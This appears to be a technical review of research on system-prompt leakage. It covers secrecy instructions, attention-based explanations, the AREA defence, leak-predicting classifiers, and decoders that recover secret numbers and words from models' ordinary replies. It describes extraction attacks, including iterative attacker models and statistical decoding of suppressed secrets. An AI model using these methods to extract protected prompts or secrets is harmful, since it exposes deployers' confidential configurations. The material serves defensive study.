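The controlled test in *Just Ask* gives more direct evidence that specific instructions protect better than generic ones. A long instruction describing known extraction techniques, how to recognise them and how to respond lowered average similarity from 0.719 to 0.587, or 18.4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the generic instruction. The specific instruction helped on all four models. These percentages probably understate the protection, because even unrelated system prompts are somewhat similar. If that background similarity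 were 0.4, the specific instruction would have removed 41 percent of the similarity above it, and the generic one 13 percent.

The test also favoured the specific instruction, which described the kinds of technique that the extraction agent used. A new technique might not match any of the descriptions. The same caution applies to *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025), in which specially written protective text reduced successful extraction of the prompt to zero. The GPTs still disclosed information about their other custom components in an average of 14.8 percent of attempts. Stronger wording can also make a single protected value easier to discover, because the model's efforts to avoid the value may give it away.

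There is less evidence about where to put the instruction. In Das and colleagues' tests, the sandwich usually did better than a single instruction after the prompt, most clearly with Falcon-3 on ChatGPT roles. But the sandwich also added a second instruction, so repetition could explain the improvement.

In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) changed only the order of the instructions. They studied KV cache compression, which saves memory by discarding some of the keys and values a model has stored for earlier tokens. With the secrecy instruction first, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B leaked little under light compression. As compression increased, most methods discarded a larger share of the secrecy instruction than of the other instructions, and leakage rose sharply. Leakage fell again at the highest levels of compression, when too little of the prompt was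 left to recite.

Moving the secrecy instruction to the end only partly corrected the imbalance, and the models then stopped following the rest of the prompt much sooner. The effect also varied with the model and the compression method, so a developer whose provider compresses stored prompts can't choose a safe position without testing it. If the model keeps the whole prompt, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either position, because leakage was already low with the instruction at the start.

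## How a request outweighs the secrecy instruction

Yang and colleagues argue that a request for the system prompt succeeds through "attention drift", drawing the model's attention away from the secrecy instruction. In three small open models, replies that leaked the prompt gave the instruction relatively less attention than refusals did, starting with the first output token. It is less certain that this shift causes leaks, because the average attention scores they report differ too little to explain a large shift, and the defence they built to reverse it also trains the model to refuse. Other researchers can predict fairly accurately, before a model writes anything, whether a request can make it leak, but they can't yet explain how the model reaches a state in which it can leak.

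### The defense attention ratio

The survey of deployed applications found secrecy instructions in about half of the prompts that leaked, so Yang and colleagues looked for a reason inside the model. When a user asks for the system prompt, the model's context contains one sentence that prohibits disclosure and a later one that requests it. They measured how the model divides its attention between the two with the defense attention ratio:

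DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

Here A_def is the average attention from the reply's tokens to each token of the secrecy instruction, and A_adv is the same average for the request. A ratio of 0.5 means that both get equal attention per token, and a lower ratio means that the request gets more.

Suppose each token of the secrecy instruction receives 0.002 of the model's attention on average, and each token of the request receives 0.006. The ratio is 0.002/(0.002 + 0.006), or 0.25. If the instruction has 20 tokens and the request has 40, the instruction receives 4 percent of all attention and the request receives 24 percent. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference in length, so a long request can have more influence than the ratio indicates.

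The main experiment combined each of 10 system prompts from LeakBench with 200 requests and 100 secrecy instructions written by GPT-4.1, giving 200,000 cases for each of three models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1 then compared the replies with the original prompts. A case counted as a leak only if the reply explicitly revealed the prompt, and as a refusal only if the model clearly declined and revealed nothing. Most of the attention measurements come from the model's last layer.

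On all three models, the ratio tended to be lower for leaks than for refusals, including when it was calculated for the first output token alone. Yang and colleagues also looked at the one to nine tokens that received the most attention as the model produced its first token. Request tokens made up a larger share of these in leaks than in refusals, most clearly on Llama-2. Yang and colleagues plot the ratios as curves but give no threshold or error rate, so it is hard to tell how often the ratio would misclassify a single reply. They also count only clear leaks and clear refusals, which makes the two groups look more distinct than they would be in practice, where many replies reveal part of a prompt.

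Yang and colleagues describe "drift" as a progressive shift of attention during a reply, but their main evidence compares leaks with refusals, which already differ at the first token.

The comparison also can't show that low attention causes leaks. Some secrecy instructions tell the model what to say when it refuses. A model repeating those words would probably attend to them, perhaps through its copying heads, so the refusal would raise the ratio. The first-token ratio is less affected, but by the last layer the model may already have selected the first word of its refusal.

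### Four stages of the attention calculation

Yang and colleagues then tried to find where the request gains its advantage. They divided the attention calculation into four stages:

1. the hidden state h, which is the vector that represents a token at that layer
2. the key k, which the head computes from h with a learned matrix
3. the attention score before the softmax, q·k/√d
4. the attention weight after the softmax

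At each stage they calculated a normalised gap between request tokens and secrecy-instruction tokens:

Δ = (X_adv − X_def) / (X_adv + X_def)

X is the average size of the stage's output. A positive gap means the request outweighs the secrecy instruction. At the last stage, the gap Δ equals 1 − 2 × DAR, where DAR is the defense attention ratio, if both use the same weights.

The gap was close to zero for hidden states and small for keys. It became clear at the third stage, where Yang and colleagues counted only scores of zero or more because the softmax gives negative scores very little weight. It rose sharply after the softmax. They attribute the third-stage gap to the query, which reflects what the model is about to write in response to the user and is therefore closer in meaning to the user's words than to the secrecy instruction.

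The paper concludes from the first stage that attention drift does not originate in the hidden states. That doesn't follow, because the gap compares only the sizes of the vectors, and vectors of equal length can point in very different directions. An attention head applies the same matrix and the same query to every token, so apart from an adjustment for position, two tokens can get different scores only because their hidden states differ.

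The gap may also be due to position. The request always comes after the secrecy instruction, so it is closer to the reply, and models often attend more to recent text. The analysis also covers only requests that caused a leak. Refused requests, or ordinary questions about cooking, might show the same four-stage pattern, which would then describe how models respond to users in general rather than explain why some requests succeed. Measuring the gaps for refused requests, and again with the secrecy instruction moved after the request, would help to separate these explanations.

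### How much the softmax can amplify

For any two tokens, the ratio of their weights depends only on the difference between their scores s:

aᵢ / aⱼ = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The softmax therefore amplifies some gaps and shrinks others. In each row below, the request token's score is 1.5 times the instruction token's, so the normalised gap before the softmax is always 0.20:

| Request token's score | Instruction token's score | Gap before softmax | Ratio of weights | Gap after softmax |
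|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.20 | 7.4 | 0.76 |

The scores that Yang and colleagues report are closer to the first row. On Llama-2, 1.537 percent of request tokens had a non-negative score, with a mean of 0.335. For secrecy-instruction tokens, the figures were 1.388 percent and 0.242. Their derivation ignores the negative scores and treats every non-negative score as equal to its group's mean. Write ρ for the share of non-negative scores and μ for their mean. The ratio of average attention per token is then

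A_adv / A_def ≈ (ρ_adv / ρ_def) × exp(μ_adv − μ_def)

For Llama-2 this gives (1.537/1.388) × exp(0.093) = 1.107 × 1.097, or about 1.22. A request token would receive 22 percent more attention than an instruction token, and the defense attention ratio would be 0.45, close to an even split. The same calculation for all three models gives:

| Model | Non-negative scores, request / instruction | Mean of those scores, request / instruction | Gap before softmax | Predicted gap after softmax | Predicted DAR |
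|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.537% / 1.388% | 0.335 / 0.242 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.583% / 3.314% | 0.727 / 0.631 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.705% / 5.839% | 0.616 / 0.523 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The gap before the softmax is calculated here from the two means. Based on these means, the softmax should shrink the gap on Llama-2, but Yang and colleagues found that the gap became much larger. The gap should hardly change on Llama-3.1. Mistral is the only model where it should clearly grow, mostly because request tokens have more non-negative scores.

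Including the negative scores could make the predicted gap smaller still. About 98.5 percent of the scores on Llama-2 are negative, and Yang and colleagues describe them only as moderately negative. The negative scores would have to be below about −6 to contribute less than a tenth as much as the non-negative ones. If they were all −2, the ratio of average attention would fall from 1.22 to 1.02.

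A few very high scores could explain the discrepancy. Suppose all the non-negative scores of the instruction tokens are 0.242, while among every 100 non-negative scores of the request tokens, 99 are about 0.28 and one is 6. The mean for the request tokens is still 0.335, but the score of 6 contributes more attention than the other 99 together. Request tokens then receive 4.6 times as much attention on average as instruction tokens, and the defense attention ratio falls to 0.18.

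The softmax could therefore produce a large final gap only if the query strongly matched a few particular words in the request, probably in particular heads. The slight average advantage that Yang and colleagues describe would not be enough. Publishing the full distribution of scores for each head would show whether such matches exist and which words they involve.

### AREA as a partial causal test

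If attention drift causes leaks, restoring attention to the secrecy instruction should prevent them. Yang and colleagues built a defence called AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring) on this idea. It keeps the system prompt and the secrecy instruction, and inserts eight learned vectors between them and the user's message. The vectors occupy token positions but don't correspond to any words, and the model's weights stay unchanged.

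Training adjusts the vectors to meet three goals at once:

- On ordinary questions, the first output token should give more last-layer attention to the secrecy instruction than to the user's message. The penalty is −log(A_def/A_usr), where A_usr is the average attention to the user's message. It is 1.39 if the instruction gets a quarter as much attention per token as the message, zero if they get the same, and negative if the instruction gets more.
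- On requests for the prompt, the model should produce a fixed refusal sentence that the secrecy instruction contains.
- On ordinary questions, the model's output should stay close to what it would have been without the defence.

The training data consisted of 200 ordinary questions and 20 leak requests. Each system prompt needs its own vectors, which took about nine minutes to train on one high-end graphics processor.

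The table gives LeakBench scores for leakage, then scores for the usefulness of ordinary answers, also from 1 to 10. SysVec, a competing defence, replaces the text of the system prompt with vectors added to the model's middle layers to reproduce the prompt's effect.

| Model | Secrecy instruction alone | AREA | SysVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.73 / 7.29 | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.08 / 3.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 / 7.64 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 1.11 / 4.36 |
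| Mistral-7B | 5.76 / 6.64 | 2.06 / 6.27 | 1.95 / 4.13 |

AREA compares well with the other defences that Yang and colleagues tested. It removed most of the leakage and lowered usefulness by only 0.4 to 0.8 points. SysVec allowed slightly less leakage but made ordinary answers much worse.

This method is a weaker test of the hypothesis because its second goal trains the model directly to refuse. To separate the effects of the two goals, an ablation on Llama-3.1-8B removed one at a time. Leakage rose clearly without the refusal goal: the model often still refused, but its explanations revealed some of the prompt's contents. Leakage rose slightly less without the attention goal, and in some of those replies the model refused at first and then complied. Untrained random vectors gave almost no protection.

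The version without the refusal goal comes closest to testing attention alone. Its training included no leak requests, so any protection against them had to carry over from ordinary questions. But even this version could have changed more than attention, because eight vectors contain about 33,000 adjustable numbers and affect every later calculation in the model. Yang and colleagues also do not report attention ratios with AREA in place, so it is unclear whether attention to the secrecy instruction increased when AREA prevented a leak.

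Researchers tested the AREA defence against requests designed to compete for attention. Some used wording close to that of the secrecy instruction, and others placed a long harmless passage before the request. On Llama-3.1-8B, AREA reduced the leakage score from 7.54 with no defence to 1.17 for the first kind, and from 6.93 to 1.22 for the second. An attacking language model that kept revising its requests did better. In that test, the researchers picked out the replies closest to the true prompt, which a real attacker could not do. After 90 rounds, the semantic similarity between reply and prompt had reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases and general descriptions.

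A more direct experiment would change only the attention scores. Adding 0.69 to the score of every token in the secrecy instruction would double each one's weight relative to tokens outside the instruction, since exp(0.69) is about 2. If attention drift causes leaks, the leak rate should fall as researchers increase these scores and rise as they reduce them.

### What attention weights leave out

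Researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain a model's behaviour. One reason for doubt, which also applies to copying heads, is that a weight shows how strongly a head selects a token but not what the head passes on. The head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. If a request token has a weight of 0.20 and a value vector of length 0.5, its contribution has length 0.10. An instruction token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4 gets a quarter of the attention, but its contribution has length 0.20. Even a large contribution may have no effect on the next word if later layers don't use it.

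Attention weights are still useful evidence, because a head can't use a token that it gives no weight. They show where information could have come from in that layer.

The choice of layer also makes attention harder to interpret, because an early layer can copy information from the secrecy instruction into the representations of later tokens. The last layer could then give the instruction little attention even though the model was following it. Averaging over all the heads in a layer could also hide a few heads that respond to the instruction.

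Yang and colleagues measured attention drift only in models with seven or eight billion parameters. They tested AREA on models with up to 72 billion parameters, where it again balanced secrecy and usefulness better than the other defences they compared. This is some evidence that AREA works in larger models, but it does not show that attention drift occurs in them.

### Predicting leaks from hidden states

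The difference at the first output token raises the question of whether a leak is already determined before the model writes anything. Dong and colleagues' classifier bears on this question because they trained it to predict leaks from only the hidden states at the last input token.

They combined their system prompts and requests into 9,328 pairs and sampled 16 replies to each. They labelled a reply as a leak if it overlapped enough with the original prompt, or if another language model judged that it contained a translation or an encoded copy of the prompt. This procedure mislabelled 8 of the 500 replies that people had also labelled. A pair counted as leaking if any of its replies leaked. Every pair contained a request for the prompt, so the classifier had to distinguish requests that worked from requests that didn't.

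The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden states by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it used the hidden states from three consecutive layers about three quarters of the way through the model. Dong and colleagues kept about a fifth of the prompts and a fifth of the requests out of training. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a leaking pair above a non-leaking one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

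| Model | New prompts | New requests | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.905 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.950 | 0.932 | 0.928 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.902 | 0.907 | 0.904 |

Classifiers with random weights scored about 0.5. On Qwen-2.5-7B, leaks became clearly predictable about a third of the way through the model's layers. The last-layer attention that Yang and colleagues measured could therefore partly reflect a result computed in much earlier layers.

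Adding a secrecy instruction to the prompts for Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed the share of pairs that leaked at least once (47.2 percent before, 47.6 percent after) and lowered the share of all sampled replies that leaked from 28.8 to 26.4 percent. A classifier trained without the instruction still predicted leaks when it was present, with an AUROC of 0.897.

The predicted risk also reflected differences between versions of the same prompt. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten new versions of each of five prompts. The original version of one prompt, which asked the model to act as a wise elderly woman with home remedies, leaked 253 times in response to the full set of requests. Its ten new versions leaked between 228 and 462 times. Across all 50 new versions, the predicted risk and the number of leaks had a Spearman correlation of 0.85.

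These results suggest that much of the outcome is predictable before the reply starts, but it isn't fully determined. The hidden states before the first token are identical for all 16 replies to the same pair, yet often only some of those replies leaked. On Qwen-2.5-7B, pairs that leaked at least once did so in about 61 percent of their replies on average. The hidden states can determine how likely a leak is, but whether a particular reply leaks also depends on the random choice of tokens.

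The classifier was also much worse at predicting how often a vulnerable pair would leak. Among leaking pairs with new prompts and new requests, the Spearman correlation between its scores and the number of leaks was only 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the classifier was also trained to rank leaking pairs.

The test with new requests includes 1,360 pairs but only eight different requests. Some requests work on nearly every prompt and others on almost none, so a classifier could score well by recognising which of the eight belong to a type that usually works. To rule this out, researchers would need to test many more new requests and compare the results with those of a classifier that sees only the text of the request.

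Leaks were harder to predict when the requests were very different. AUROC fell to about 0.85 when Dong and colleagues used requests that a computer had optimised to cause leaks. These requests often look like nonsense. Only 46 of the 1,632 succeeded, so this estimate is based on few leaks.

### A signal in token probabilities

Reading hidden states requires access to a model's internal calculations, which standard software for running models usually doesn't provide. However, the software usually does provide the probability of each token in the input. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities in *The Model's Tell* to look for signs of a leak request.

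The LeakGauge method adds a short text, called a gauge, after the user's message. One version is a general statement that the model will now give its system prompt. The model processes the whole sequence once without writing a reply, which yields a probability for each token of the gauge, given everything before it. A small neural network converts these probabilities into a risk score. If a request has made disclosure more likely, the model should give a higher probability to a statement that it will disclose.

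They compared this behaviour gauge with an exact gauge, which consists of the first 20 tokens of the protected prompt, on 11 open models with between 8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. When both the prompts and the requests were new, the behaviour gauge reached an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.991, and the exact gauge 0.813 to 0.962. On Llama-3.1-8B, translating the system prompts into Japanese while leaving both gauges in English lowered the exact gauge's AUROC from 0.923 to 0.647, but the behaviour gauge's stayed at 0.98. The behaviour gauge therefore seems to respond more to whether disclosure is likely than to particular words in the prompt.

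These figures are not comparable with those for the hidden-state classifier. Zhang, Dong and colleagues trained LeakGauge to distinguish leak requests from ordinary questions, regardless of how the model replied, so a request that the model would always refuse still counts as a positive case. A high score therefore indicates an attempt, which may not succeed.

Detecting attempts is also an easier task, because the ordinary questions came from a general-knowledge collection and look very different from requests for a system prompt. Even an unrelated gauge about planning a weekend trip reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.83 on the nine models tested with it. The behaviour gauge did clearly better, so the meaning of its text matters, but part of the signal comes from general differences between the two sets of inputs.

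### Why prediction is not explanation

A classifier can find information in a model that the model doesn't use. One example comes from research on a related problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect from hidden states whether the latest tool result contained such an attack. On unfamiliar attacks, tasks and agent instructions, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models.

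The models still often followed the hidden instructions. In difficult settings, attacks on Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 34.6 percent of the time. The success rate fell to zero when the researchers used the classifier to decide when to insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. The hidden states had contained the information, but the model hadn't reliably used it.

The same could be true of prompt leakage. A hidden state might predict a leak because it represents a decision to comply, or because it represents some feature of the request that correlates with success. We can't tell which from a linear classifier's accuracy. Dong and colleagues call what they detect an "intent" to leak, but they also write that they are far from explaining how it works.

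An experiment in *The Model's Tell* goes further by changing the hidden state. Zhang, Dong and colleagues took only leak requests to Llama-3.1-8B and divided them by whether the reply reproduced at least half of the protected text. They averaged the hidden states before the first output token in each group, then subtracted the "not leaking" average from the "leaking" average to get a direction that points towards leaking.

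They then changed the hidden state in one layer, at the last token of the input, and made no changes while the model wrote its reply. Adding this direction generally increased the amount of protected text in the replies, and subtracting it generally reduced that amount. The LeakGauge score moved the same way. So changing the hidden state before the model writes its first word affects how much it reveals, which the classifier results alone could not show.

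Zhang, Dong and colleagues call the direction "leakage-related" because it could include other differences between the two groups, such as a general readiness to do what the user asks. The experiment also doesn't show whether attention to the secrecy instruction is involved. To find out, researchers could add the direction and measure the defense attention ratio in the layers that follow. If the ratio fell as leakage rose, they could hold the attention weights at their original values. Attention drift would be part of the cause if this stopped the extra leakage, but probably a side effect if the model still leaked just as much.

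## How protecting a secret can reveal it

A model can avoid a protected number so consistently that the number's absence reveals it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) call this "suppression" in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They gave secret numbers to eight commercial models, and none disclosed a secret when asked directly. But decoders trained on the models' ordinary replies recovered up to 82 percent of four-digit secrets. Suppression seems to explain part of this, although other features of the replies also carry information. The evidence mostly concerns short numbers, in conditions that favour the decoder, and it doesn't show that anyone could recover a whole system prompt this way.

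### A missing number

Suppose a system prompt contains the code 47 and an instruction never to reveal it. A user asks for random numbers from 00 to 99, and the model chooses evenly among the other 99 values. After n numbers, the expected count of other values that have not come up is

99 × (98/99)ⁿ

| Numbers given | Other values expected to be missing |
|---|---|
| 100 | 35.9 |
| 200 | 13.0 |
| 500 | 0.6 |
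| 1,000 | 0.004 |

After 500 numbers, 47 is missing, and on average fewer than one other value is missing too. The odds are slightly better than even that 47 is the only missing value. A filter that blocks replies containing "47" would never block any of these replies, because none contains it.

Real models don't choose numbers evenly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that models give each number when asked for a random one. When choosing from 1 to 100, models trained to follow instructions typically almost never gave 1 or a multiple of 10. Suppose a model normally gives 50 once per thousand numbers and 42 twenty times per thousand. By chance alone, 50 would be missing from 500 numbers 61 percent of the time, but 42 only about once in 24,000 times. A missing 42 is therefore strong evidence that the model is avoiding that number, but a missing 50 is not.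 An observer first has to learn how often the model normally gives each number, which can be done by training a decoder.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that chat-trained models also repeat numbers less often than a random process would. They therefore cover the range in fewer draws, which makes a missing value slightly stronger evidence.

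### The test on eight commercial models

Fairoze and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They put a random 1-, 2-, 4- or 8-digit number in the system prompt and told the models to keep the number secret. They then made 18 kinds of harmless request, from lists of random numbers to recipes and quizzes.

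For each model and length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each request for each secret. Because they had written the system prompts, they knew the secrets and could train decoders, most of them small language models, to predict each digit from the text of the replies. They tested the decoders on the tenth of the secrets held out of training. Decoders trained on shuffled answers did almost no better than guessing.

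To check for open disclosure, the researchers sent each of the eight models five direct requests for each of four secrets. None of the 160 replies revealed the secret. The check was modest because the requests were blunt and the secrets had only one or two digits. It doesn't show that these models would resist disguised requests or a persistent attacker.

The decoders did much better. They recovered one-digit secrets every time from six models, 99 percent of the time from Grok 4.1 Fast and 37 percent from GPT-5.4 nano. They recovered every two-digit secret from Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, the best results were 82 percent for Opus 4.6 and 44 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight digits, the best decoder got 41 percent of the digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while guessing would get 10 percent. If the digits were independent, it would get all eight right about once in 1,250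 attempts.

These are best-case figures. Fairoze and colleagues report the most successful request, number of replies and decoder for each model and secret length, and choosing the best of many results inflates accuracy. On 100 test secrets, the best of 18 useless decoders would typically get about 16 percent of first digits right by chance. This could account for most of the 19 percent they report for the first digit of eight-digit secrets on GPT-5.4 nano, but not for the high rates on other models.

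The 82 percent recovery rate for Opus also depended on adapting the requests to the digits recovered so far. With fixed requests, the rate fell from 82 to 44 percent for Opus and from 44 to 23 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To get the four-digit results, the decoders must have used broader patterns than a single missing number, such as changes in how often certain digits appeared at the start of a number. If a model avoided one four-digit value and chose evenly among the rest, an observer would need about 92,000 numbers before expecting fewer than one other value to be missing by chance. Ten replies with 20 numbers each contain only 200.

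### Measuring suppression

For a secret of N digits, Fairoze and colleagues define

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

P(secret) is the share of the model's N-digit numbers that equal the secret, and 10⁻ᴺ is the share expected if the model chose all numbers equally often. If a model gives a two-digit secret 0.4 percent of the time instead of the expected 1 percent, suppression is 0.6. Suppression is 1 if the model never gives the secret, 0 if the secret appears at the chance rate, and negative if it appears more often.

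The even baseline of 1 percent can mislead for a single secret such as 50, which many models avoid even when it isn't the secret. Averaging equally over all 100 two-digit secrets removes this problem, because a model's usual rates for the 100 values add up to 100 percent and so average exactly 1 percent.

If suppression causes the leakage, Fairoze and colleagues argue, four things should follow:

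- A decoder should recover the protected number but not other numbers in the prompt.
- Models that suppress more should leak more.
- A more emphatic secrecy instruction should increase leakage, by increasing suppression.
- Leakage should grow as training makes a model better at following instructions.

They measure leakage partly by how uncertain the decoder remains about the secret. If qᵢ is the probability that it gives to the correct digit at position i, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

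H = Σᵢ average of (−log₂ qᵢ)

For a two-digit secret, a decoder that gives each possible digit a probability of one tenth has 6.64 bits of uncertainty left. If it always gives each correct digit a probability of one half, 2 bits remain. Lower values therefore mean more leakage.

### Other numbers and other models

To test whether decoders find only the protected number, Fairoze and colleagues added other numbers to the prompt. They either labelled the secret as a secret code or listed it in a file of personal details. The prompt also contained either three other numbers of the same length or six numbers of mixed lengths in a short biography. The table gives the share of two-digit secrets recovered, where guessing would recover 1 percent:

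| Model | Secret code, three other numbers | Secret code, biography | Personal file, three other numbers | Personal file, biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.9% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 44.6% | 31.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 34.7% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.8% | 29.0% | 13.9% | 0.3% |

The decoders named the other numbers at about the chance rate throughout. This agrees with the prediction, but a decoder trained to name the protected number would be unlikely to name a different one even if the prediction were wrong. The models' own output is better evidence. Opus gave the protected number between 2 and 11 times less often than the other numbers in its prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave it.

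The paper's main text describes recovery as far above chance in all four conditions, which is true of Gemini 3.1 Pro but not of two other models in the table. On those two, recovery fell to chance when the secret was in a personal file beside a biography. For four-digit secrets, recovery in this experiment was 0.3 to 2.3 percent on Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, well above the 0.01 percent expected from guessing but far below the headline figure of 82 percent.

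Suppression also correlated with leakage across the eight models (Spearman correlation 0.95), but mostly because some models leak a lot and others barely leak. Among the three models classified as leaky in this analysis, the correlation was 0.50. That is no evidence of a trend, because with three models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

Opus, for example, suppressed the secret less than GPT-5.4 did (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more (4.18 bits of uncertainty about the secret remained, against 5.54). Its suppression was also far from total. In 500 two-digit numbers, Opus would give the secret about twice on average instead of five times, so the secret would often still appear.

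Another experiment shows that some of the leakage doesn't involve numbers in the output. Fairoze and colleagues sent 178 real user messages to six of the models, each with a one-digit secret, and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. On Opus, a decoder that used a numerical summary of the text's meaning still identified the secret 61 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. Counting digits in the full replies identified it 16 percent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. Even GPT-5.4 nano left a detectable trace, most visibly in the length of its replies. The formula for suppression doesn't measure these traces.

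### The wording of the instruction

Secrecy instructions usually reduce open disclosure, and detailed ones tend to work better. Fairoze and colleagues found that a forceful instruction can have the opposite effect on statistical leakage. They trained each decoder with one standard instruction, then tested it on replies that the model had written under four others. The table gives the share of digits recovered from two-digit secrets:

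| Model | Long formal policy | Secret placed after the instructions | Standard | One short line | Personal file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.3% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 49.1% | 42.0% | 17.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 71.2% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.6% | 14.2% | 23.1% | 24.1% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | 1.3% | 3.4% |
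| GPT-5.4 nano | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

On Opus, accuracy was 5.4 percent with a single line but 64.3 percent with a policy that also banned paraphrasing or encoding the secret. Opus barely suppressed the secret when the wording was casual. Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed it almost completely with every wording, and its leakage hardly changed.

The low figures are harder to interpret than the high ones. A decoder could fail with the one-line instruction because less leaked, or because the information leaked in a form the decoder hadn't learned to recognise. The test also used only ten secrets, which is probably why some results fall below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The results for the long policy are stronger evidence, because on Opus and GPT-5.4 the decoders did better with this unfamiliar wording than with the wording they had trained on.

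A long policy may therefore stop a model from reciting its prompt but make a short code inside the prompt easier to infer. Measuring both kinds of leakage under the same five wordings would show how large this trade-off is.

### Training stages of OLMo-3

Fairoze and colleagues also tested two-digit secrets on four successive versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model. The base version, trained only to predict text, left 2.91 bits of uncertainty about the secret. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, lowered this by 0.98 bits. Preference training, which uses comparisons between pairs of answers, made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it by another 0.52 bits, to 1.37.

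The increase in leakage after training fits the prediction, but most of the leakage was already present in the base version. The base version leaked 3.73 of a possible 6.64 bits, about 70 percent of what the final version leaked. Suppression probably doesn't explain the base version's leakage, because a base model has had little training in obeying a secrecy instruction. It may instead be repeating numbers from its context.

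The rest may not come from suppression either. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Ansari compared, tuning made the model choose numbers less evenly. If replies vary less for reasons unrelated to the secret, a decoder can detect the secret's effect more easily. Measuring suppression at each of the four stages would help separate these explanations.

### Avoidance in stories

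Models can also give away a secret word by avoiding it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word and asked each for a short story. The same model then read two stories and chose the one written with that word in the prompt, so guessing would be right half the time. Five of the models chose correctly 64 to 79 percent of the time when the writer had been told not to mention the word or hint at it. No story contained the word itself, but these stories tended towards subjects related to it. With "violin" as the secret word, one story described an old stringed instrument and its bow.

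A stronger instruction, to avoid every theme or image associated with the word, lowered the reader's accuracy to well below half for six of the seven models. For GPT-5.4 it fell to 8.8 percent. The reader usually chose the wrong story because the right one had unusually little to do with the secret word. Someone who knew this could reverse every choice for GPT-5.4 and be right 91 percent of the time.

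In an especially clear example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse under the stronger instruction, including stories written when the secret was "violin" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

The stronger instruction did make the word much harder to name. With up to 20 guesses, readers named it in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction but only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Avoidance is therefore most revealing to someone who already has a short list of candidates. A decoder for digits has such a list, with only ten options at each place.

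To avoid a word, a model probably needs some internal representation of it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained classifiers to detect concepts in the hidden states of three small models. The signal was strongest when a prompt asked the model to include the concept, weaker when it banned the concept, and weakest when the concept was absent. This shows that the hidden states contain information about a banned concept, but not that the model uses that information to avoid the word.

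A ban can also make a model more likely to mention what it forbids. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found this rebound immediately after instructions not to mention something, and it grew with longer distracting text. A model that gave a banned number unusually often would also reveal which number was banned.

### PINs in unrelated lists

Something like this may have happened in a second study of secret numbers. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model, with an instruction not to reveal it. They then asked for lists of ten random even numbers. Because they had the model's weights, they didn't need to train a decoder. They inserted each candidate PIN s into the same prompt and calculated how likely the model would be to write the observed list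 y, which has T tokens:

score(y, s) = (1/T) Σₜ log Pr(yₜ | prompt with s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

They added the scores for all the lists and chose the PIN with the highest total. Small differences add up quickly. If each of 20 independent lists is 1.6 times as likely with the true PIN as with a rival, the lists together are about 12,000 times as likely.

Using a single list, Bhardwaj and colleagues picked the right answer from four PINs and "no PIN" 77.2 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. With about 20 lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs among 10,000 possibilities and ranked 36 of the 50 in the top five. For this test they removed every list that contained the PIN, its digits in another order, or a number that differed from it by one digit.

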